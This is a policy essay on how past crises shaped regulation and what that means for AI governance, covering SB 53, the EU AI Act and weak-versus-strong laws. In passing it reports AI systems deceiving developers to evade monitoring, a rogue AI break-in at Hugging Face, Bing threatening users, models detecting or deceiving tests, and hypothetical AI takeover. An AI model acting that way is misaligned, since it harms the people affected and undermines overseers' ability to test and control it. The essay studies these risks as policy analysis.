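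People only partly agreed on the cause. Everyone knew who had fired the shots, but they disagreed about whether the remedy lay in gun laws, mental health care or school security. The amendment also fit the crime poorly, because the gunman had used weapons that his mother bought legally. Some opponents objected on principle, and another shooting would not weaken that objection. *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks* (2013), a press release from Senator Roger Wicker's office, explained his vote as a defence of the constitutional right to bear arms.

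Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. It tightened background checks on buyers under 21 but did not require checks on all private sales. Connecticut and New York had strengthened their own laws within months of Sandy Hook. If a federal AI law overrides state laws, advocates who lose a vote in Congress will not be able to turn to the states instead.

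### After COVID-19

Congress spent trillions of dollars on relief, vaccines and treatment during the pandemic, but was much less willing to pay for protection against the next one. In 2021 the White House proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, then lowered its request to a $15 billion down payment. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reported that the bill then before Congress contained $10 billion. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) put the figure at $3 billion, probably because it listed $7 billion for public health departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention separately. The bill, a huge package of social and climate spending, passed the House but failed in the Senate, mainly over its total cost.

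In March 2022 the White House (2022) asked for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, which Congress did not provide. That December, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a large spending bill. The Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023) describes it as the first set of cross-cutting reforms to pandemic policy since COVID-19 began. A Senate committee drew on ideas from 41 bills to write it, so Congress had plenty of draft legislation. But the act authorises programmes without funding them. One section lets officials use an existing emergency fund to distribute medical stockpiles, but that fund held $56,500 in July 2023.

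In Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022), Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worried that people would think Congress had "checked that box" on pandemic preparedness. By March 2024 much of Congress had moved on. Axios (2024) reported that renewal of the main preparedness law had stalled and that Republicans were promoting a spending package that took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money.

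The act also created a White House office to coordinate pandemic response. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reported that the office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, none from mid-2025, and one official from July 2026. Downs thought that agencies created during a period of alarm nearly always survive. This one survived in law but had no staff for about a year. An advocate who wants an AI agency to outlast public interest therefore has to secure its budget and staff as well as its legal existence.

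Preparedness lacked a majority willing to pay for it. The argument over where the virus came from cannot explain the missing money, because stockpiles and disease monitoring help whether a virus escapes from a laboratory or spreads from an animal. The way Congress bundles bills also mattered. The 2021 money was part of a package that failed because senators opposed it for other reasons, while the PREVENT Act passed as part of a spending bill that Congress needed to pass anyway.

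The disputed origin mattered more for laboratory research. People who blame a laboratory accident have much more reason than those who blame the wildlife trade to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Soares cited the absence of a ban on such experiments as evidence that governments ignore warnings. That evidence weakened in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers and institutions that fail to report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

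This was still a slow and partial response. It came more than six years after the pandemic began, and Congress would have to pass a further law to stop all such work, including privately funded experiments. A later president could also withdraw the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an earlier set of research rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace them, but they took more than 14 months.

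### When warnings led to treaties

A newsletter on AI and geopolitics, theoptionspace, published a comparative study of when warning shots lead to international agreements. Its four main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, with the earlier SARS and Ebola outbreaks as background to the last. The four cases are well documented and often cited in debates about AI, and they led to different amounts of cooperation. The study defines a warning shot broadly enough to include a scientific discovery.

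It judges the cases by five conditions: an institution that can bring governments together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political incentives to cooperate, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met all five and produced two treaties in five months. When scientists found the ozone hole, the institutions, remedies and political support were largely in place. Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, did no harm abroad and exposed problems the United States could fix by itself. The accident led to American reforms but no treaty.

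COVID-19 was a mixed case. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, but governments disputed the cause, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. Countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in May 2025, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records. The treaty cannot open for signature until countries finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim to finish the annex by May 2027.

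The study draws five conditions from only four cases, so almost anything that Chernobyl and the ozone hole have in common will look important. It illustrates the conditions with those same cases, which does not test them, and it presents them only as a rough map. A larger problem is that it counts agreements without assessing whether they would prevent the next disaster.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

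On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation, and Moscow admitted to an accident only after Sweden pressed it.

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided on 21 May to have two agreements drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

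Under the first convention, a country must immediately notify others if radiation from an accident could cross the border and endanger them. It must then supply details such as the likely cause and the weather forecasts needed to predict where the radiation will go. The second convention lets a country ask others for help in a nuclear emergency. Those countries must promptly decide whether they can help, but they have no duty to send help. Neither convention regulates how anyone designs or runs a reactor.

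The agreements covered these subjects partly because the agency had already done much of the work on them. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations includes earlier guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance. As with the American statutes, preparation seems to have shaped what the agreements contained.

The other reason is that several governments did not want binding safety rules. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that compliance with international reactor standards was still voluntary five years after Chernobyl. The United States and other countries thought mandatory standards would infringe national sovereignty. No treaty on reactor safety followed until the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which commits countries to general principles instead of detailed standards. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland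 proposed amending the convention to apply the safety standards for new plants to older ones. Other countries did not accept the amendment, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reported.

Counting only treaties understates how much Chernobyl changed, because some prevention happened without one. The Soviet Union modified its other Chernobyl-type reactors. Nuclear operators around the world founded an association to review one another's plants, modelled on one that American companies had set up after Three Mile Island.

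### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed a hole in the ozone layer. The ban is a rare example of a government restricting a profitable product mainly because of a scientific prediction, although spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up.

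In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation and set out how they could add binding protocols later. It did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened it into a phase-out. According to theoptionspace, every country has ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

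The study's account of the ozone hole as a warning that worked because a solution was already available is only partly right. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators therefore set it aside and relied on predictions of worldwide ozone loss. Governments had also planned to negotiate a protocol before they knew about the hole. The discovery probably made them more willing to accept strict limits, but they might have agreed on some limits without it.

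The substitutes were not quite ready either. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them. So the prospect of a law helped produce the substitutes that made complying with it affordable. An AI policy might work the same way. For example, companies would have more reason to invest in reliable shutdown methods if they expected a rule requiring them.

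### How a response can miss

Governments often fix whatever went wrong last time. The notification convention addressed Soviet secrecy, which had left other countries without warning, but it would not have stopped the explosion. The 2026 research policy similarly restricts federally funded experiments of the kind that some people blame for COVID-19, but generally allows purely computational research, even when that research designs new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI's role in dangerous biology without banning it. The restrictions still apply once a federally funded researcher plans to make the agent, which narrows this gap, but they do not stop somebody with private money from making it.

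If an AI system disabled a hospital network, legislators might likewise ban AI from running hospital networks. The ban could prevent another such outage and still leave the developer free to train a more capable system with the same faults.

Legislators may also strengthen defences without addressing the source of the danger. Most of the PREVENT Act concerns preparedness and response, such as stockpiles, health data and medical supplies. This makes sense for pandemics, because dangerous viruses will keep emerging in nature however carefully laboratories work, and societies recover from most outbreaks. Backup systems and better cybersecurity would also limit the damage from many AI accidents and crimes. But such defences are a much weaker substitute for prevention if an AI system could take control permanently, because nobody could recover afterwards.

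The most harmful mistake after a crisis is to speed up the dangerous technology. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped produce a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. It also gave Soviet leaders another reason to want more missiles, and they greatly enlarged their arsenal over the next decade, though some of the expansion was already planned. An AI-assisted attack by a rival could push a government into a similar race.

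That possibility makes preparation more valuable. In the first invented example, the risk of catastrophe after a clear warning shot was 10 per cent. Suppose instead that governments have a one-in-four chance of responding by racing, and that a race raises the risk to 22 per cent. The average risk is then 13 per cent (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 22). A prepared plan that halved the chance of a race would reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points, even if it did nothing else. This benefit is easy to overlook if we assume that, without a plan, governments' response to a clear warning would be useless at worst.

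### How far the cases apply to AI

Together with the six American statutes, these cases make 11 crises, too few and too selectively chosen to show what share of crises lead to laws. In all eight cases that concerned what Congress would do, somebody had at least part of a proposal before the crisis or soon after it, so we can't compare them with a case that had none. The background-check amendment does show that a ready text is not enough to get a law passed.

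The regulated technology also changed much more slowly than AI does. In 1987 governments restricted the same CFCs that had worried scientists in 1974, and Chernobyl-type reactors stayed in use for decades. An AI bill can go out of date before a crisis comes, much as the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed bill did within months.

The Montreal Protocol contains a partial remedy. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical already on its list, and the change binds all of them without separate ratification. An AI law could similarly let an agency adjust the law's technical thresholds. But adding a new chemical to the protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. AI regulators would probably encounter new kinds of system more often than ozone negotiators encountered new chemicals, so they would need wider powers, which legislators may be reluctant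 to grant.

CFCs resemble frontier AI in that a few large companies made most of them. But DuPont could expect to sell the replacements. AI companies have no safer product that promises the same profits, so they have more reason to resist limits for as long as they can.

Governments would also find it harder to agree on the cause of an AI accident than on the source of Chernobyl's fallout, which investigators could trace to a reactor. No AI agency has the standing that the IAEA had in 1986, after decades of building a network of experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. Even the five months the IAEA needed would be a long time in AI development, and governments that had to create such an agency first would probably take years.

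## Powers and reporting duties built before a crisis

An agency that already oversees an industry can usually respond to an accident much sooner than one that legislators still have to create. People in AI policy sometimes use the informal phrase "regulatory surface area" for what such an agency can draw on. The phrase has no agreed definition, but here it means the information that companies must give the government, the legal authority to act on it, staff who can understand it, a definition of which companies or systems the law covers, and procedures for acting fast.

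A gap in any of these can hold up the rest. Suppose again that an AI system disables a hospital network. An agency that receives no reports may learn about it from the news. Without engineers, it may be unable to judge the developer's explanation. Without legal authority, it can only publish an opinion. If the law is vague about whom it covers, the developer's lawyers can argue for months that it doesn't apply. If officials have no emergency procedure, they may have to propose an order and wait for public comments while the system keeps running.

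A law can create a lot of surface area without being strict. For example, it might require every large AI company to register and answer officials' questions without requiring any of them to change anything. A ban on one kind of model would be strict, but officials could enforce it and still know little about the rest of the industry. Surface area is also different from the size of the agency. Twenty engineers who can demand a company's test results have more surface area than a thousand inspectors who can only request them.

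### How existing powers help

A reporting duty can reveal a hidden accident, as in the earlier hypothetical example. Good records and trained investigators can then show that AI was the cause, which may turn a weak warning into a clear one.

Once officials know what went wrong, existing authority lets them order a fix without waiting for a legislative vote. If their powers are too narrow, legislators can amend a law that already has definitions, an agency and a budget. That should be quicker than negotiating all three from scratch, though opponents can use the amendment debate to try to weaken the law.

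### Three Mile Island

The American response to the Three Mile Island accident illustrates most of this. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every commercial reactor in the country. By late May the owners of other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer had agreed to keep them shut until they made changes, and NRC orders had made those agreements binding. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year. In 1980 it required plants to report serious events within an hour and to have emergency plans for roughly the surrounding ten miles. It needed no new founding statute for any of this, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already let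 it change the conditions of a licence.

In June 1980, 15 months after the accident, Congress amended the law to raise the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. Congress could take its time because the NRC was already acting, so the existing powers probably saved less than those 15 months. With no regulator in place, Congress would probably have moved faster and written a worse law.

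The NRC's powers and reporting duties did much less to prevent the accident. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. The consequences were minor because the reactor was running at low power and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that a repeat could be serious. The NRC also knew about the event, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning. A reporting duty does little good if the people who receive the reports don't recognise which ones matter.

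Powers to act quickly also have a drawback. Nuclear companies complained that the NRC ordered changes faster than anyone could judge whether they were worth making. In 1985 the commission adopted a rule that most new requirements for existing plants must improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify the expense.

### What California's officials can find out

No government has an AI regulator with the NRC's powers. The table shows the powers officials had in December 2026 under the main American and European laws and at the two best-known testing institutes.

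| | What officials learn | What they can order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing directly; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents within 72 hours of the developer determining that one occurred | Nothing directly; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
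| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Using other articles, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model and impose fines | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Results of tests that companies agree to | Nothing | No founding statute as of April 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Results of tests that companies agree to | Nothing | No statute requires companies to take part |

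SB 53 has been in effect the longest of the American laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. These summaries are especially useful if a dangerous model might cause harm before anyone outside the company has seen it.

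The act recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: a loss of control that kills or injures someone, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk coming true. The fourth does not require harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

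An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers without anyone having to tell the state, if nobody gets hurt and the incident doesn't fit the description of deception. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the Hugging Face break-in below the reporting threshold.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the act gives officials no power to demand a test or stop a model. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that they also have no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so they depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to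 assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report violations of the law but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law.

The law's definitions could also go out of date. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General update who is covered. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California lists the same date for the first public summary of incidents, so the public has not yet seen the results of the reporting duty.

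In November 2026 California published recommendations for much stronger powers, none of which is law yet. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

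### Other laws and the testing institutes

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind. New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which gives the state an obvious place to put skilled staff.

European officials can get more information and have more power to act. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents along with possible fixes. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible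 disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, requires the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The voluntary Code of Practice defines "without undue delay" by giving its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. But most frontier developers are American, and withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't stop its developer from running it in California.

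The testing institutes have expertise but no power to compel anyone, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to write it into law and fund it properly. They put the funding of AISI, the British institute, at roughly ten times CAISI's. But according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, companies can refuse AISI's tests or reject its findings, and AISI does not publish the results.

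Reporting duties and expertise are therefore badly distributed in the United States. State laws require companies to report, while the federal government has more of the people who could make sense of the reports. Winter and Bullock think most states lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to federal agencies, which would help if those agencies had staff ready to review them.

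### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to spend almost without limit now on building the capacity to regulate AI, but to delay heavy rules until they are clearly needed.

The case depends on four assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it. Some government oversight of it is inevitable. Institutions that can provide that oversight take years to build. The last assumption matters most for timing. If building an agency takes three years and a clear warning comes one year before a catastrophe, a government that waits for the warning will have its agency two years after the catastrophe.

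Under these proposals, the federal government could keep a reserve corps of private experts to call on in an emergency, and protect employees who report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law. Independent auditors could check companies' claims once reporting duties are working. An agency, rather than the legislature, could decide which models count as "frontier" and update the definition as technology changes. Winter and Bullock would also leave state AI laws in place until Congress has a replacement.

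ICLE, a law and economics research centre, uses option value to recommend nearly the opposite. It wants governments to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and to gather evidence before they impose costs they can't reverse. Winter and Bullock also worry that rules are hard to undo. But waiting preserves an option only if the government can still use it later, and existing law gives officials few ways to learn what happens inside an AI company. ICLE's approach is cheaper if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but it does worse if AI is dangerous and the warning is short or easy to miss.

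Radical optionality has its own weakness in the no-warning scenario. Officials may be well informed but have no binding rules to enforce, so nothing happens unless someone decides to act. Even if disclosure reveals a hidden danger, as Dickens expects, the news may not alarm Congress enough to pass a bill. The if-then rules that Winter and Bullock suggest would help if legislators passed them in advance and chose a trigger that the danger sets off.

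### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a common objection to AI regulation, that there is too little evidence to justify it, applies to some rules and not others. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Limited evidence about a risk can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because people learn about the risk from the label.

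Companies have good reasons not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Lawyers routinely advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If every developer must write risk assessments that officials and courts can read, a company can no longer protect itself by not investigating the dangers.

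Most of the paper's 15 goals are therefore duties to document something, such as security measures or shutdown procedures. By its count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of them. The United States and Britain each met one, by having a government AI institute. SB 53 has since filled some of the American gaps, and its defenders make a similar argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting risks serious harm.

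One worry is that disclosure will lead to heavier rules. *Pitfalls* answers that any such rules would come about because the evidence persuaded people. That is fair as long as the evidence is balanced, but incident reports record only what went wrong. Officials who read about 40 failures without learning how many million tasks the same systems completed could easily overreact. Aviation regulators compare accidents with the number of flights, and an AI reporting law could likewise require basic figures on use.

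### Misuse and capture

Governments can misuse powers they acquired for safety. Winter and Bullock cite the 2026 dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. The measures it took or threatened included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to change a model.

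Radical optionality leaves emergency powers off its list because of such cases. Information powers are safer, though an official could still overwhelm an unpopular company with requests for documents or leak its secrets. The harder problem is that the NRC needed orders as well as knowledge to respond quickly in 1979. Radical optionality would give an AI agency something like the NRC's engineers and reports but few of its powers to make companies act. Congress could reduce the danger of abuse by making shutdown orders expire within days unless a judge extends them. Officials could then act quickly in a crisis without gaining lasting power over a company they dislike.

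An agency can also end up serving the companies it regulates. This is a particular risk in AI because few people understand frontier systems and most of them work for the developers. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third now works for the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves mean that a regulator's staff may be assessing former colleagues or future employers. They don't show that anyone's judgement was biased, and an agency that refused to hire from industry might have no experts.

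Some people hope to avoid both problems by having private organisations check AI systems. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that this would not remove the government's power, because the government would still have to grant these verifiers licences, access to companies' systems and authority to demand information. Private verifiers could also be easier to capture if companies choose and pay them. California has at least anticipated this problem by passing a law, alongside a new framework for verification organisations, that creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

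### Regulating models or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

The computing power used to train a model may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by spending longer on each question. It also released a much smaller version that almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds for training computing power, yet beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Computing power is also hard to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

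Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or a hundred small models might together cause harm that none could cause alone. A law that covered models showing dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become risky if the firm is careless. Regulating products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, which change slowly.

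The main drawback of regulating companies is that a small company could produce a dangerous model. Rules for the original developer also do little to control how other people use a model once the developer releases it for anyone to download or a thief copies it. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

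SB 53 combines the two approaches but leaves two gaps. A company's revenue matters only once it passes the computing threshold, so a rich developer whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the act. A covered company is also encouraged, but not required, to report incidents involving its smaller models. A law that covered all the models of any developer that passed either threshold would close both gaps.

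Such a law would sometimes cover companies that pose little danger. This hardly matters for a reporting duty, because it only creates some unnecessary paperwork. A power to shut systems down needs a narrower definition, because a mistake could put a harmless company out of business. Legislators may also find a poor choice hard to correct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early design decisions can constrain policy for a long time. The EU AI Act, which regulates models, is already an example. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies an existing model has created a new one, with its own full set of duties.

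## Whether weak early laws lead to stronger ones

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require little of AI companies beyond paperwork, and some supporters defend them as a first step. On this view, a modest law makes a stronger one easier to pass because it gives officials experience, gives other legislatures a text to copy, and creates groups who want the rules to work. The opposing view is that legislators have limited willingness to regulate an industry, and passing a modest law uses it up. Companies can then respond to proposals for stronger rules by saying the matter is settled.

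A weak law's effect on later laws can easily matter more than what it does by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak law removes one point of catastrophe risk, and that a strong law would replace it and remove eight instead. The strong law has a 25 per cent chance of passing. If the weak law doesn't affect that chance, it reduces expected risk by 0.75 points. If it raises the chance to 35 per cent, it reduces expected risk by 1.45 points. If it lowers the chance below about 14 per cent, it does net harm.

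### Dickens on light-touch laws

Dickens examined how each of the common light-touch proposals might lower the risk of extinction and concluded that their direct effects would be small. A mandatory test might catch a dangerous model, but a model able to kill everyone could probably deceive its testers, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks might just lead them to write frameworks that commit them to nothing.

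Most of the benefit is therefore indirect. A government standards body settles who will oversee the companies if a later law calls for oversight. Test results could help legislators decide when a developer must shut a model down. Dickens could not see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve on its own, but a government that wanted to restrict training would need it. Dickens prefers tests to incident reports for revealing alarming behaviour, because reports depend too much on luck and the first serious incident may come too late.

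Dickens weighs this against the lost campaigning time and the danger that politicians will lose interest in passing more rules, which Dickens calls regulation fatigue. Slower development would also delay some useful technology. Dickens concludes that weak laws are good but strong ones are a lot better, and calls the arguments for concentrating on strong ones far from definitive. In the past, strong laws have followed some weak ones, while other weak laws have stayed weak. Even where a strong law followed, a change in public attitudes may have produced both.

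### The case against starting small

Some critics think a weak law can be as harmful as no law. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that such a law makes the industry's behaviour look legitimate and lets business continue as usual. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use, several companies that had opposed regulation said they supported it. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that relied on optional audits and consultation.

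The example shows that companies steered a legislature towards a mild law, but it doesn't show that the mild law blocked a stronger one. In 2021, a year after the state law passed, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. Brennan and colleagues also call transparency duties necessary and urgent. They worry most about a federal law that would require disclosure and stop states from requiring anything more, and their case for that worry is much stronger.

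Other people fear that early rules will be based on wrong ideas and become hard to change. The online essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through invented scenes. In one, a safety engineer wants to investigate a new model's unexplored capabilities, but the manager insists on fixing its trouble with recognising tattooed or pierced faces, because an agency with outdated rules won't approve the model otherwise. In another, the same agency refuses computing power for a harmless safety experiment but approves large companies' requests, which fit its forms.

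These scenes illustrate a worry but are not evidence for it. The essay is also about heavy regulation, which would take up much more of a safety team's time than a duty to publish documents. But its point about forms and procedures applies to modest laws too, if they require particular tests that soon go out of date.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the internet's basic protocols as an example of early choices that lasted. Engineers designed them for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. A court convicted the student, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and by 2002 the network had so many commercial users that it was too late to secure its foundations.

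The California Report takes this as a reason to build in safety early, though someone who fears bad early rules could see a reason to wait. Waiting would not have made the internet safer, because the insecure design was already spreading. A law is also easier to change than a protocol that millions of machines share, if enough legislators want to change it.

### Small favours and large ones

Psychologists have tested a version of the stepping-stone idea on individuals. In an experiment published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, 76 per cent of this group agreed to have a large, ugly billboard on their lawn, compared with 17 per cent of homeowners who had received no earlier request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

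Later experiments found much weaker effects. Dickens relies on a 1983 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, by Arthur Beaman and colleagues. It found mixed results, some opposite to the predicted effect. A 1984 meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, roughly the difference between 42 and 58 per cent of people agreeing. The effect appeared only when the request was for something that helps other people.

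Regulation fatigue has a psychological counterpart called moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 217 results from about 31,000 participants. In foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help or donations, a first good deed made a second more likely, by 0.44 standard deviations. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second choice was a bad act, such as cheating, with a smaller effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Declining to vote for another safety law is more like refusing to help than like cheating, so these experiments provide little evidence of regulation fatigue.

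The foot-in-the-door experiments provide little evidence either way about legislatures. The usual explanation of the effect is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. A legislature has no self-image, and elections may replace many of its members before the next vote. Legislators also hear from lobbyists between votes, unlike the homeowners between the two requests. And a weak law can make a strong one seem unnecessary, whereas the small sign didn't have that effect on the billboard. At most, the experiments suggest that a legislator who voted for a weak law might be slightly easier to persuade the next time.

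### How laws create supporters and opponents

Political scientists study the question more directly, using the term policy feedback for the ways a law changes the politics that follow it. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell showed how this happened with Social Security, the American state pension. Pensions gave older people money, time and a shared interest to defend. Older people had once been less politically active than younger adults but became more active, and politicians found the programme very hard to cut.

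Feedback can also weaken a law. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued in 2015 that a policy can undermine itself if it imposes losses on well-organised groups or if its results disappoint people. Safety regulation is more vulnerable to this than pensions are, because its costs fall on a few companies that are well aware of them, while the people it saves from accidents don't know that it saved them.

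Some laws create businesses that profit from stricter rules. Jonas Meckling and colleagues found in 2015 that most governments with a carbon price had first supported renewable energy, which built up an industry that stood to gain from further climate policy. The nearest equivalent in AI is auditing. Illinois's frontier AI law requires outside audits, so audit firms would benefit if more states did the same. But they might not want the audits to be strict. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

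### Clean air and toxic chemicals

Air pollution is the best-known American example of weak laws leading to a strong one. In 1955 Congress funded research and did little else. The Clean Air Act of 1963 gave grants to state agencies and let federal officials intervene in some disputes through slow conferences and hearings. A 1965 law provided for national limits on exhaust from new cars, and a 1967 law required states to set air quality standards region by region. By 1970 no state had a full programme. Congress then ordered national air quality standards with deadlines, required cuts of about 90 per cent in the main pollutants from new cars, and let citizens sue to enforce the law.

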